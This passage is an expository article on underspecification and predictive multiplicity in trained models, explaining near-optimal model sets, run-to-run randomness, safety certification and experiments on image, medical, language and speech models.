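# Underspecification and predictive multiplicity in trained models

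## Training pipelines, held-out tests and the model that gets certified

A training process is underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual held-out test but behave differently elsewhere. Predictive multiplicity is the related problem of equally accurate models giving conflicting predictions for the same case, as when one model approves a loan applicant whom another rejects. Statisticians noted at least as early as 1989 that different models can perform equally well. This became a safety question when developers began putting single trained models into medical devices and seeking approval to use them in aircraft, with test scores as part of the evidence.

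### What the pipeline returns and what the test measures

A training pipeline is everything that goes into producing a model. It includes the training data, the architecture (the form of the function, such as a neural network of a given size), the loss (a number for how wrong a prediction is), the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to reduce the loss), the developer's settings for all of these, and the sources of randomness. The resulting model is a function *f* that takes an input *x*, such as a photograph of a mole, and predicts its label *y*, such as benign or malignant. Once training stops, the model consists of the architecture and a long list of fixed weights.

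Developers usually draw a model's starting weights at random, and they also shuffle the order in which the optimiser receives the training examples. A computer generates all these random choices from one number, the seed. Training with a different seed normally produces different weights, and nobody has a reason to prefer one seed to another. In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) name hardware, along with initial weights and data order, as an arbitrary influence on the result, so fixing the seed does not by itself guarantee the same model twice. Training is bitwise-reproducible if every rerun yields exactly the same weights, bit for bit.

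Before anyone uses the model, the developer scores it on a held-out test: examples that the developer kept out of training but drew from the same distribution as the training data. "Distribution" here means the whole process that generates the cases, with its particular mix of patients, clinics and cameras. If *P* stands for that distribution and ℓ for the loss, the held-out test estimates the expected loss

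$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],$$

which is the average loss over all the cases that *P* could generate. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, a study by forty researchers, most of them at Google, treat a good held-out score as a kind of contract about the model's aggregate performance on future data from *P*. The contract is worth having, but it is narrow. It concerns an average, so a model can meet it and still do badly on a small group of cases. And it concerns *P*. A new hospital or a new camera brings a distribution shift, that is, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, and the contract does not extend to that.

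A held-out test is also only a sample, so small differences in score mean little. Suppose one model gets 1,800 of 2,000 test cases right and another gets 1,796. The standard error on the first score is about 0.7 percentage points, but the models differ by only 0.2 points, so a developer who ships the first has no real evidence that it is better.

Any sensible account of "equally good" therefore needs a tolerance. The near-optimal set consists of all the models a pipeline could return whose held-out performance is within a stated tolerance of the best. If $\mathcal{F}$ is the collection of models the pipeline could return, $R^*$ the lowest expected loss among them and ε the tolerance, the set is

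$$\mathcal{F}^*_\varepsilon = \{f \in \mathcal{F} : R_P(f) \le R^* + \varepsilon\}.$$

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, recommend a tolerance wide enough that the set probably includes the model that would do best in deployment, and they suggest confidence intervals for out-of-sample performance as a guide. Their set differs from the one above because they measure error on the training data, arguing that their models are simple enough to generalise, and include every classifier of a given form, whether or not an ordinary training run would produce it. D'Amour and colleagues include only models the pipeline could return. This narrower set is the relevant one for safety evidence, because the model in the device came out of a pipeline.

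Which models a pipeline "could return" depends on what is allowed to vary, which may be the seed alone or also small design choices that a developer might as easily have made differently. D'Amour and colleagues sample this set by rerunning the pipeline with small changes, usually to the seed. They call this a conservative check, since a few dozen reruns will not find every model in the set.

### Underspecification and predictive multiplicity

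A pipeline is underspecified when its near-optimal set contains many distinct models that cannot be distinguished by held-out performance. The pipeline may also leave undetermined how a model behaves on inputs unlike any in the training data. Predictive multiplicity occurs when near-optimal models give conflicting predictions for the same case, which may be an ordinary one.

Marx and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. There are 100 cases with two yes-or-no features, 25 cases for each of the four combinations. The correct label is positive when exactly one feature is present and negative otherwise. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight line between positives and negatives, must get at least one combination wrong, so no linear classifier scores above 75 out of 100. Four of them reach 75, each wrong on a different combination. Any two of the four disagree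 about 50 cases, and there is no case on which all four agree. The tolerance here is zero. A larger test set drawn from the same distribution would not break the tie either, because the four really are equally accurate. (From conflicts like these Marx and colleagues build measures of how many people the choice of model affects.)

Underspecification can also be present when classifiers agree on every training example. Marx and colleagues draw a second case, in which two such classifiers rely mainly on different variables. As long as the variables rise and fall together, each person gets the same prediction whichever classifier the developer keeps. If a shift separated the variables, the classifiers would start to disagree, and the original data could not show which one to trust.

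### Where the names come from

The terminology is inconsistent because three groups of researchers approached the problem with different concerns. Breiman (2001), a statistician, was concerned with explanation. In *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, he described a "Rashomon Effect", named after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give very different accounts of the same incident. He pointed out that there are about 140,000 ways to choose five predictors out of thirty for a linear regression. Many of these subsets typically come within 1% of the lowest error, and each gives a different picture of which variables matter. He found the same with more flexible models. Removing a random 2–3% of the data could change a decision tree's shape entirely, with almost no change in test error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and reached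 32 distinct solutions with about equal test error.

The near-optimal set is also commonly called the Rashomon set, after the film Breiman cited. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici used the term in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), which studies how much a model depends on each variable. Some researchers in this area don't see the set as a problem. Breiman believed that accuracy and simplicity conflict, but *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) uses his observation that many models can be equally good to argue that the trade-off vanishes in such cases. For prediction, it recommends models that people can interpret. On this view, a large near-optimal set is useful because it offers more models to choose from.

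Marx and colleagues coined "predictive multiplicity" to shift attention from explanations to decisions. If two models disagree about whether someone will reoffend, that person cares about the prediction, whatever either model implies about the causes of reoffending. A year later, D'Amour and colleagues, who were interested in what happens after deployment, adopted the term "underspecification" by analogy with a system of equations that has more unknowns than independent equations and therefore many solutions. In *Revisiting Rashomon* (2021), a comment for the twentieth anniversary of Breiman's paper, D'Amour connected the terms and admitted that he had noticed only after finishing the 2020 underspecification study that Breiman had already run a small version of its central experiment.

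### Structural failure

A model can also fail in use because the training data reward the wrong cue. Every well-trained model from the pipeline then relies on that cue and fails under shift in the same way, so the failure doesn't depend on which of several equally good models was chosen. This is structural failure. The usual example comes from skin-cancer diagnosis, where doctors mark suspicious lesions with violet surgical ink.

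Winkler and colleagues, in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019), photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink. They ran the photographs through a neural network that already had European approval as a medical device. Without ink, the network correctly classified 84.1% of the benign moles. With ink, it correctly classified 45.8%, so false alarms rose from 17 to 58. When the researchers cropped out the ink, 3 false alarms remained.

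D'Amour and colleagues use this case to explain why retraining doesn't fix a structural fault. The doctor who drew the mark may have known things about the patient that the picture does not show. If so, ink in the training images carries real information about the diagnosis, and the model with the lowest expected loss on the training distribution has to use it. A model that ignored the ink would do worse on the held-out test. But once the network helps make the diagnosis, the images no longer contain marks it can rely on.

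In the ink study, Winkler and colleagues tested one network and suggested a surplus of inked melanomas among its training images only as a possible cause of the fault. They did not retrain it to see whether other networks from the same pipeline would have the same fault, so the case illustrates structural failure but does not confirm that this was one.

Retraining can distinguish a structural fault from underspecification. Suppose a developer trains ten networks that differ only in seed, checks that all ten have about the same held-out score, and repeats the ink comparison on each. If the fault is structural, all ten should be about equally bad. If the pipeline is underspecified in this respect, some networks will flag the inked moles and others will not. D'Amour and colleagues look for this variation between models rather than a uniform drop. The seed spread of a quantity is its variation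 across training runs that differ only in seed. A pipeline can have both problems, with every network losing accuracy on inked moles but by very different amounts.

The ink comparison is a stress test, a test of one required behaviour that the held-out test does not check. It tests an invariance requirement, a condition that the output must not change when someone alters the input in a specified way, in this case by drawing on the skin around the mole. D'Amour and colleagues use three kinds of stress test, which compare subgroups, shift the test data or modify individual inputs.

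The remedy depends on whether a failure is structural or comes from underspecification. Retraining with another seed will not fix a structural failure, so the developer has to change the data or the task setup. If the pipeline is underspecified, the near-optimal set may already contain a satisfactory model, but selecting on held-out performance alone cannot identify it.

### Requirements, tests and one frozen version

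Conventional safety assurance works from written requirements. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), from the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems, adopts an international standard's definition of assurance as justified confidence that a claim is true, supported by an argument that links the claim to evidence and that others can audit. In aviation, engineers write requirements for the aircraft, derive requirements for each system from them, and then derive requirements for each item of hardware or software in that system. They design each item and test it against its requirements, then do the same tests for the system and the aircraft. Each lower-level requirement traces back to one above, and the rigour of the process depends on how much harm a failure could do. The evidence applies to one frozen version. The US Federal Aviation Administration's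 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) extends this rule to models that do not change in service. A manufacturer may retrain a model on flight data, but each new version has to go through assurance again.

The certified model is the frozen set of weights that an authority approves and an operator deploys. (This differs from certified robustness, which is a formal proof about how a model responds to small changes in its input.) The FAA concedes that no engineer derived such a model's weights from the requirements for the item, and that nobody can trace a network's thousands of weights back to those requirements. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) makes a similar point in a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, and adds that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process that produced it. Without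 this traceability, the argument for certifying the model has to rely much more on tests than it does for ordinary software.

A certified model is one of many that its training pipeline could have produced. If the manufacturer of a skin-lesion classifier had used another random seed, it would have obtained different weights with the same held-out score, and possibly different behaviour on images from a new camera or of a mole marked with ink. The held-out test still seems sufficient for the behaviour it measured, because it was run on the model that will be in the device. But a safety case usually also depends on behaviour that nobody tested. The held-out score alone can't establish that behaviour, because another model from the same pipeline could have the same score and behave differently.

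## Why one training pipeline can return many equally good models

### Two cues that always agree

A classifier with only two weights can already have this problem. Suppose it has to tell two kinds of animal apart, with labels +1 and −1, from two cues, shape and texture, which also take the values +1 or −1. The classifier computes

$$w_1\cdot\text{shape} + w_2\cdot\text{texture}$$

and predicts the sign of the result. In the training data both cues always match the label, so the result is $w_1+w_2$ times the label. Any weights with $w_1+w_2>0$ give the right answer in every training case. They also give it in every held-out case, because those cases come from the same distribution.

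Suppose texture has the wrong sign in 30% of cases in deployment. In those cases the model's output is $(w_1-w_2)$ times the label. A model with $w_1>w_2$ stays at 100% accuracy, and a model with $w_1<w_2$ falls to 70%. Models with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2) therefore both have perfect test scores, but their accuracy differs by 30 points in deployment. This isn't a structural failure, because a model that relies on shape does as well on the training distribution as any other.

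In this example, the starting weights determine which model the pipeline returns. Gradient descent, the basic method behind most optimisers, repeatedly moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the loss. Shape and texture are equal in every training case, so both weights always move by the same amount and $w_1-w_2$ keeps its starting value. If the developer draws both starting weights from the same distribution, half of all seeds lead to a model that relies more on texture than on shape. More training data of the same kind would not change this.

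The cues don't have to agree perfectly. If texture were wrong in one training case in a thousand, the model with weights (1, 2) would be expected to score 99.9%. On a test of 2,000 cases it would make about two mistakes, which would fall within a reasonable tolerance.

The problem also occurs in genetic prediction, because people tend to inherit neighbouring DNA variants together. D'Amour and colleagues predicted pressure inside the eye from 129 clusters of highly correlated variants. They trained 1,000 linear models, each with a different selection of one variant per cluster, on 82,309 people whom they classed as British from their genetic data. The models did about equally well on other British people. On 14,898 people outside that group, their errors varied much more, and a model's rank among the British was only weakly related to its rank elsewhere (a rank correlation of 0.135). One model,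 whose variants a standard genetics tool had picked, was slightly better than the rest on the British test but no better on the other group.

### An epidemic with two unknowns

Underspecification doesn't require a large model, or a wrong one. D'Amour and colleagues show this with the SIR model of an epidemic, which divides a population of size $N$ into susceptible, infected and recovered people. If $S$ and $I$ are the numbers susceptible and infected,

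$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S, \qquad \frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{I}{N}\,S - \frac{I}{D},$$

where $\beta$ is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease and $D$ is the average number of days for which they remain infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this one number and leave $\beta$ and $D$ themselves open.

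The pairs $\beta=0.3$, $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$, $D=2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 a day. In a city of a million people with ten initial infections, the model predicts about 545 infected people on day 20 with the first pair and about 543 with the second. If a forecaster fitted the model to some of those 20 days and tested it on the others, both pairs would pass.

The peaks are very different. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

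$$\frac{dI}{dS} = -1 + \frac{N}{R_0 S}, \qquad R_0=\beta D,$$

where $R_0$ is the number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible. Infections peak when $S = N/R_0$. Integrating from the start of the epidemic to that point gives the largest share of the population infected at one time:

$$1 - \frac{1+\ln R_0}{R_0}.$$

For the first pair, $R_0$ is 3 and the peak is about 30%, or 300,000 people in the city. For the second pair, $R_0$ is 1.4 and the peak is about 4.5%, or 45,000 people.

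D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from the SIR equations themselves, so the model they fitted had exactly the right form. They fitted it by gradient descent from different starting values of $D$, and the starting value determined the forecast. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using outside evidence, such as measurements of how long patients carry the virus, to narrow down $D$.

### A network with random features

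Many neural networks have more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights fit the training data exactly. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a network of this kind that is simple enough for exact calculation. The model is

$$f_W(x) = \theta^\top \sigma(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a random matrix with one row for each neuron, and σ is a simple nonlinear function applied to each neuron's input. The pipeline never trains $W$. It learns only the output weights θ, so the choice of $W$ plays the role of the seed. When there are at least as many neurons as training examples, the pipeline takes the smallest θ that fits all the examples exactly. Gradient descent reaches the same solution if it starts from zero.

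In the limit of a very large network and dataset, two independent choices of $W$ give models with the same held-out error. Their mistakes, however, have little in common. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the amounts by which the two models miss the correct value on the same input. If both have mean squared error $R_P$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[(h_1-h_2)^2] = 2R_P - 2\,\mathbb{E}[h_1h_2].$$

Across a wide range of network sizes the left-hand side comes close to $2R_P$, which means that the models' mistakes are almost uncorrelated.

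The next step is to find a shift that harms one model and spares the others. D'Amour and colleagues add the same small vector $x_0$ to every test input. If the correct output is $b^\top x$, this raises a model's error by approximately

$$\left((b-\mu W^\top\theta)^\top x_0\right)^2,$$

where μ is a constant that depends on σ. The vector $\mu W^\top\theta$ is the model's approximation to $b$, so a shift does damage to the extent that it points along the model's own mistake about $b$. They choose one model and point $x_0$ along its mistake, after removing any part of the shift that would change the correct output. This roughly triples the chosen model's error. The error of a model with an independent $W$ barely changes, because its mistake points in another direction.

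The calculation depends on strong assumptions. The inputs are uniformly distributed on a sphere, the correct output is a noise-free linear function of the input, and the first layer stays random, whereas an ordinary network would train it. The calculation also takes the numbers of input dimensions, neurons and examples to infinity in fixed proportions, although simulations with 80 input dimensions agreed with the theory. The models hardly differ when there are few neurons relative to examples.

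The shift is also adversarial, because constructing it requires knowing the weights of the model under attack. When the input has many dimensions, a shift in a random direction would do little harm to any of these models. So the result shows that a typical model has a weakness that equally good models lack, but not how often a new hospital or camera would expose it. D'Amour and colleagues argue that something similar happens in practical pipelines, but only experiments on real networks under realistic shifts can support that.

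### What varies from run to run

Ordinary networks train all their layers, and the seed affects more than their starting weights. The optimiser processes the training examples in small batches, usually in a new random order on each pass through the data (an epoch). Many pipelines use dropout, which switches off a random subset of neurons at each step, and many randomly alter the training images, for instance by flipping them.

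The arithmetic can also vary between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions matters. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 from left to right, but 1 if the subtraction is done first. Graphics processors perform many additions in parallel, and the order can change from run to run. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, note that the libraries that common training software relies on usually allow this variation because it makes them faster. Large jobs spread over many machines can also combine their updates in a different order each time, according to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), which describes a standard test of training speed. One of the tasks in that test, learning to play Go, took a noticeably different number of epochs to reach the target quality even in runs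 with the same seed.

Rounding differences this small matter because early training amplifies them. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made tiny disturbances to identical training runs. Early disturbances reliably led the runs to different solutions, but the effect shrank quickly for disturbances made later in training. Summers and Dinneen changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent, and the resulting networks disagreed about as much as networks from unrelated runs. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced this result but found that it depends on how long training lasts. Graphics-processor arithmetic can be enough by itself. Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2021), in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, held everything else constant and saw the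 weights diverge within 100 steps.

### Which source matters most

Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most, partly because they measure different things. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, found that data order matters most. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000, and tracked the gap in error rates between men and women. In 50 runs with the same data order and different starting weights, the gap rose and fell almost in step across epochs, with an average correlation of 0.94 between runs. In 50 runs with the same starting weights and different data orders, the average correlation was 0.04.

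One explanation is that the gap depends mostly on the last batches the network trained on. Researchers tested this by taking 1,000 saved models with different training histories and training them all further on the same sequence of batches. The gaps converged within about an epoch. Predictions were least stable for the smallest group in the data, women with high incomes, so the gap varied a lot while the overall score stayed fairly steady.

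Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, looked at overall accuracy and disagreement between models and reached a different answer. They trained pools of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the data order, only the dropout pattern, or all three. On three datasets of tabular measurements, starting weights generally had the largest effect. On two image datasets, where they used a larger type of network, the effects of the sources of variation differed much less. Because the data and the network changed together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

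The optimiser's step size may explain some of the conflict. Jordan lists earlier studies that disagree in the same way, including one by Fort and colleagues in 2019, which found that data order matters less than starting weights when the steps are too small. That fits the two-cue classifier, where gradient descent never changed the initial difference between the weights. Still, there is no reason to expect one ranking to hold for every pipeline.

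Asking how much each source of randomness contributes may also be a mistake, because the contributions don't add up. On one of the tabular tasks, recognising spoken letters, Apicella and colleagues measured a standard deviation in accuracy of 1.6 percentage points when only the starting weights varied, 1.2 for data order and 0.9 for dropout. If these effects were independent, they would combine to about 2.2 points, but the measured figure with all three varying was 1.5. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, cite earlier findings that the sources have similar effects that do not add, so they vary only the seed in their own study. Such results would be expected if early training amplifies any small difference, in which case fixing one source would do little to reduce the variation while another still varied.

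### How large the set is

Researchers estimate the size of a neural network's near-optimal set by training a pool of models and counting those that perform within the tolerance of the best one.

In some pipelines, almost every run produces an equally good model. Jordan trained a network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs with 10,000 test images. After full training, the best and worst runs scored 1.4 points apart on the test. But when he split the test images in half, the best quarter of runs on one half scored only 0.02 points above average on the other, so most of their advantage did not carry over to new images.

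Jordan explains the spread by treating each run's errors as independent coin flips. If $e_i$ is the share of runs that misclassify image $i$, and there are $n$ images, the variance of the test score is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i(1-e_i).$$

Only images on which runs disagree contribute to this sum, and so to the spread in scores. The formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the experiment gave 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in true accuracy, on the distribution the test images were drawn from, is about one-twentieth of the variance in test scores. The exceptions he found were unstable training and test data from a shifted distribution, where the runs did differ in true accuracy.

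On the spoken-letter task, however, some seeds do give worse models. The test has about 1,560 cases, so independent errors at the models' accuracy could produce a standard deviation of at most about 0.9 points, but the measured value is 1.5 points.

The size of the set also depends heavily on the tolerance. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 100 runs is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. For the spoken-letter task, a tolerance of one point would then admit about 3 runs out of 100, and a tolerance of three points about 30. For Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, the standard deviation was 0.2 points, so a tolerance of one point would admit nearly all 100. Apicella and colleagues saw this pattern when they tried tolerances from 0.1 to 3 points. The set grew steadily on the tabular tasks and took in almost the whole Fashion-MNIST pool at small tolerances.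 The bell curve is only a rough guide, because Coakley and Gundersen found in 18,600 runs that scores often did not follow one. They also found that forecasting models produced nearly three times as many unusually bad runs as image classifiers.

A tolerance can be too strict or too loose to be useful. At a tolerance of 0.1 points, a spoken-letter model drops out of the set for making two more mistakes than the best model, a difference well within the noise of the test. *Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) studies software that automatically trains and compares many kinds of model, and uses tolerances of up to 25% of the best score. If the best accuracy were 88%, a model with 66% accuracy would count as near-optimal. Set sizes from studies with such different tolerances are not comparable.

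Noise in the data tends to make the set larger. Apicella and colleagues cite this as a 2023 result by Semenova and colleagues, and a short calculation gives one reason for it. Suppose that one model always predicts the true label, another differs from it on a fraction $p$ of cases, and a fraction $q$ of the recorded labels, chosen at random, are wrong. Where the models differ, the better one appears to be wrong with probability $q$ and the other with probability $1-q$. The gap between their measured error rates is therefore

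$$p\,(1-2q).$$

With clean labels and a tolerance of one percentage point, the second model can differ from the first on at most 1% of cases and still be in the set of equally good models. This limit rises to 2.5% if 30% of the labels are wrong, and to 10% if 45% are wrong.

A large set of equally good models is not necessarily varied. In the tabular experiments of Apicella and colleagues, varying the data order or dropout usually gave larger sets than varying the starting weights, but the models in them disagreed less about individual cases. Counting weight settings exaggerates variety even more, because reordering the 64 hidden neurons of a small network, along with their connections, changes the list of weights but leaves the function exactly the same.

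One alternative is to count distinct patterns of predictions on the available data, as Woźnica and colleagues do in one of their measures. Networks that differ only in the order of their neurons then count as one model, but this method can miss underspecification completely. For the two-cue classifier, the count stays at one until the data include cases in which shape and texture indicate different classes.

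## Experiments: equal test scores, different behaviour under shift

To find out whether a real pipeline is underspecified, researchers have to find or build cases where its models might behave differently, then test many of its models on those cases.

### How the experiment works

The usual form of this experiment comes from a 2020 preprint by D'Amour and colleagues, published as a journal article in 2022. As in the retraining check for the ink fault, researchers retrain the model with new seeds, confirm that the held-out scores are practically equal, and then run the stress tests. The second step removes runs that trained badly, so their failures aren't mistaken for underspecification.

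If the models score differently on a stress test, there are three things to check. The first is how much the scores vary across seeds on the stress test compared with the held-out test. A small stress test gives noisy scores, so it can show some extra variation even if the models are equally good. The second is whether the held-out score predicts the stress-test score. If it does, the developer can mostly avoid the problem by keeping the model with the best held-out score. The third is whether the differences are systematic, meaning that they come from something the models learned and would appear again on new cases of the same kind.

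### Fifty image classifiers

The best-known result concerns ResNet-50, a standard image network, trained on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs. D'Amour and colleagues trained it 50 times. On the ordinary test images the accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.001, a tenth of a percentage point. This is a typical figure: Picard, in a 2021 study that *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) cites, also found 0.1 points over 50 seeds, with half a point between the best run and the worst. (The 2026 study found a standard deviation of 28.8% over ten seeds for certified robustness.)

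D'Amour and colleagues tested their 50 networks on ImageNet-C, which contains the same test images with common kinds of damage, such as motion blur. On strongly pixelated images, the standard deviation of the networks' accuracy was 0.024. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks are about 4.5 standard deviations apart. That is less than half a percentage point on clean images but about 11 points on pixelated ones.

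The coin-flip formula that Jordan used for test scores gives a limit on how much of this could be chance. A term $e_i(1-e_i)$ is never larger than 1/4, so if the networks' errors were independent, the standard deviation of a score on $n$ images could not exceed

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{n}},$$

which is about 0.22 points for ImageNet's 50,000 test images. The spread on clean images is below this limit, but the spread on pixelated images is more than ten times above it. A network that does worse than its siblings on one pixelated image must therefore tend to do worse on many others. The seed presumably affects how much a network relies on fine detail that pixelation destroys, although the scores alone can't confirm this.

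As with Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks, much of the difference between the clean scores may be luck, so the clean score doesn't help the developer choose. Held-out accuracy often tracks accuracy under shift among networks of different designs, but these 50 share a design and have nearly the same score. One stress test isn't a good substitute for another either. D'Amour and Heller plotted one arbitrarily chosen network across tests of pixelation, contrast, motion blur and brightness, and its position on one test was a poor guide to its position on the others.

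Pretraining on more data did not remove the effect. D'Amour and colleagues took a model from BiT, a family of larger image models that Google pretrained on 300 million images, and fine-tuned it (trained it further) on ImageNet 30 times, changing only the fine-tuning seed. The variation followed a similar pattern. However, only some of the corruption tests varied this much, and computer-generated damage is a convenient substitute for the shifts that a deployed system would encounter.

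### Cameras, skin types and hospital routines

The medical experiments used more realistic shifts, and their results are harder to interpret. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The training data came from several types of camera, and the stress test used a type not included in training. D'Amour and Heller report that performance on the new camera varied more between seeds than standard validation would suggest.

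The ordinary test had 3,712 images, however, and the new-camera test had 287. Under the coin-flip model, the seed spread shrinks with the square root of the number of images, so the smaller test would show a spread about

$$\sqrt{3712/287} \approx 3.6$$

times as wide even if the new camera made no difference. The size check therefore needs a much larger ratio here than it does for ImageNet-C, where both tests contain the same images. Ten models are also few for estimating a spread. I would treat the retinal result as a good reason for a developer to run the test on a new camera, and as weaker evidence than the pixelation result about how large the effect is.

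In the dermatology experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained models to recognise common skin conditions from photographs and scored each skin type separately, without using a new data source. Overall accuracy was stable across seeds, but accuracy within skin types was not. If a group makes up 5% of the test set, its accuracy can fall by 10 points while overall accuracy falls by only half a point, and a small gain in other groups would offset even that. Small groups also give noisy scores, so the caution about the retinal test applies here too. Trained laypeople estimated the skin types from old photographs, so some may be wrong.

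A third experiment examined individual decisions by models that predicted acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, from electronic health records. These records contain physiological signals, such as the level of a substance in the blood, and operational signals, such as the time at which staff took the sample. Operational signals can help with prediction because hospital routines reflect how worried staff are about a patient, but routines differ between hospitals. D'Amour and colleagues altered the operational signals and counted the decisions that changed. The changed decisions differed from model to model, so the seed affected which patients would lose or gain an alert when the routine changed.

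Both imaging pipelines were research prototypes, and D'Amour and colleagues validated them only on randomly held-out data. Regulated medical devices go through further checks, including clinical validation. The experiments therefore show what a held-out test misses, but further checks might catch some of those failures before they reached a patient.

### One hundred sentence classifiers

Researchers had seen the same pattern in language tasks before D'Amour and colleagues named it. In 2018 Weber and colleagues trained 50 networks on an artificial task of replacing symbols. All scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but on the other test where they varied most, their accuracy ranged from nearly 0% to over 90%. The result is less surprising because such studies deliberately left certain kinds of example out of the training sets. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize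 together*, ran the same kind of experiment with ordinary text.

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google had released the year before, 100 times on a dataset called MNLI. Each MNLI example is a pair of sentences, and the model has to decide whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, and only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small final layer differed.

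The 100 models behaved very similarly on ordinary MNLI examples. Their accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and a pair of models gave the same label to 93.1% of examples on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 models were right about 6,526 and all 100 were wrong about 526.

The stress test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to make crude shortcuts fail. One such shortcut is to assume that a sentence follows from another if all its words appear there. This shortcut can help a model do well on MNLI, but it also leads the model to conclude from "The nurse thanked the pilot" that "The pilot thanked the nurse." The table gives results for the pairs on which the shortcut is wrong, where guessing would score 50%. The examples are new but follow the HANS patterns.

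| Pattern | First sentence | Does not follow | Lowest | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The nurse thanked the pilot. | The pilot thanked the nurse. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase | The nurse beside the pilot thanked the cook. | The cook thanked the pilot. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause | The nurse thanked the pilot who the cook met. | The pilot thanked the cook. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
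| Conjunction | The nurse met the pilot and the cook. | The pilot met the cook. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The nurse was thanked by the pilot. | The nurse thanked the pilot. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

Every model got almost all of the passive sentences wrong, which looks like a structural failure in which training this version of BERT on MNLI doesn't teach the distinction. On the other four patterns, some seeds produced models that handle most cases and others produced models that handle almost none. A developer who had trained one model and tested it on swapped subjects and objects could have reported either a total failure or a modest success, and either report would have been accurate about that model but misleading about the pipeline.

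These differences are systematic. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that Juneja and colleagues later found that the models that did well on the word-overlap pairs and the models that failed lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is a region of low loss in the space of possible weights, and two models are in the same basin if some simple path joins their weights without the loss rising much along it. Sorting the 100 models by basin gives essentially the same two groups as sorting them by their scores on these pairs. The successful models make some use of syntax, while the others treat a sentence roughly as an unordered collection of words.

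McCoy and colleagues suspected that the models would have varied even more if pretraining had also been repeated. D'Amour and colleagues tested the effect of pretraining by pretraining BERT with five different seeds and fine-tuning each version 20 times, giving 100 models per task. If only the fine-tuning seed mattered, models from the same pretrained version would be no more alike than models from different ones. The stress tests measured reliance on gender stereotypes, for instance whether a model rates a sentence about a nurse as closer in meaning to a sentence about a woman than to one about a man. The models differed in how strongly they relied on these stereotypes, and part of the difference followed the pretraining seed. A developer who downloads a pretrained model therefore inherits effects of its pretraining seed that repeating the fine-tuning can't reveal.

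Fine-tuned models don't always have equal held-out scores. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For the smaller model, test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but he estimated that only 0.21 points reflected real differences in accuracy. For the larger model the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so some seeds gave a clearly worse model. A stress test on all 1,000 runs of the larger model would mix the effects of underspecification with those of bad training, unless the experimenter first removed the runs that scored poorly on an ordinary test.

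### A speech recogniser trained six times

The most detailed recent replication, *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy, September 2026), examines whether the differences in a speech recogniser's accuracy between demographic groups depend on the seed. Researchers usually measure such differences on one trained system and report the uncertainty from the choice of test recordings, but not the uncertainty from training.

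Ginjala and colleagues fine-tuned Granite-Speech-2B, in which one network encodes the audio, a projector condenses the encoding, and a language model writes the transcript. They trained only the projector and a small set of weights added to the language model. Every run started from identical released weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout. Runs could also differ through any rounding differences on the graphics processor, which they didn't control. Sharing the starting weights should make runs more alike than random starting weights would.

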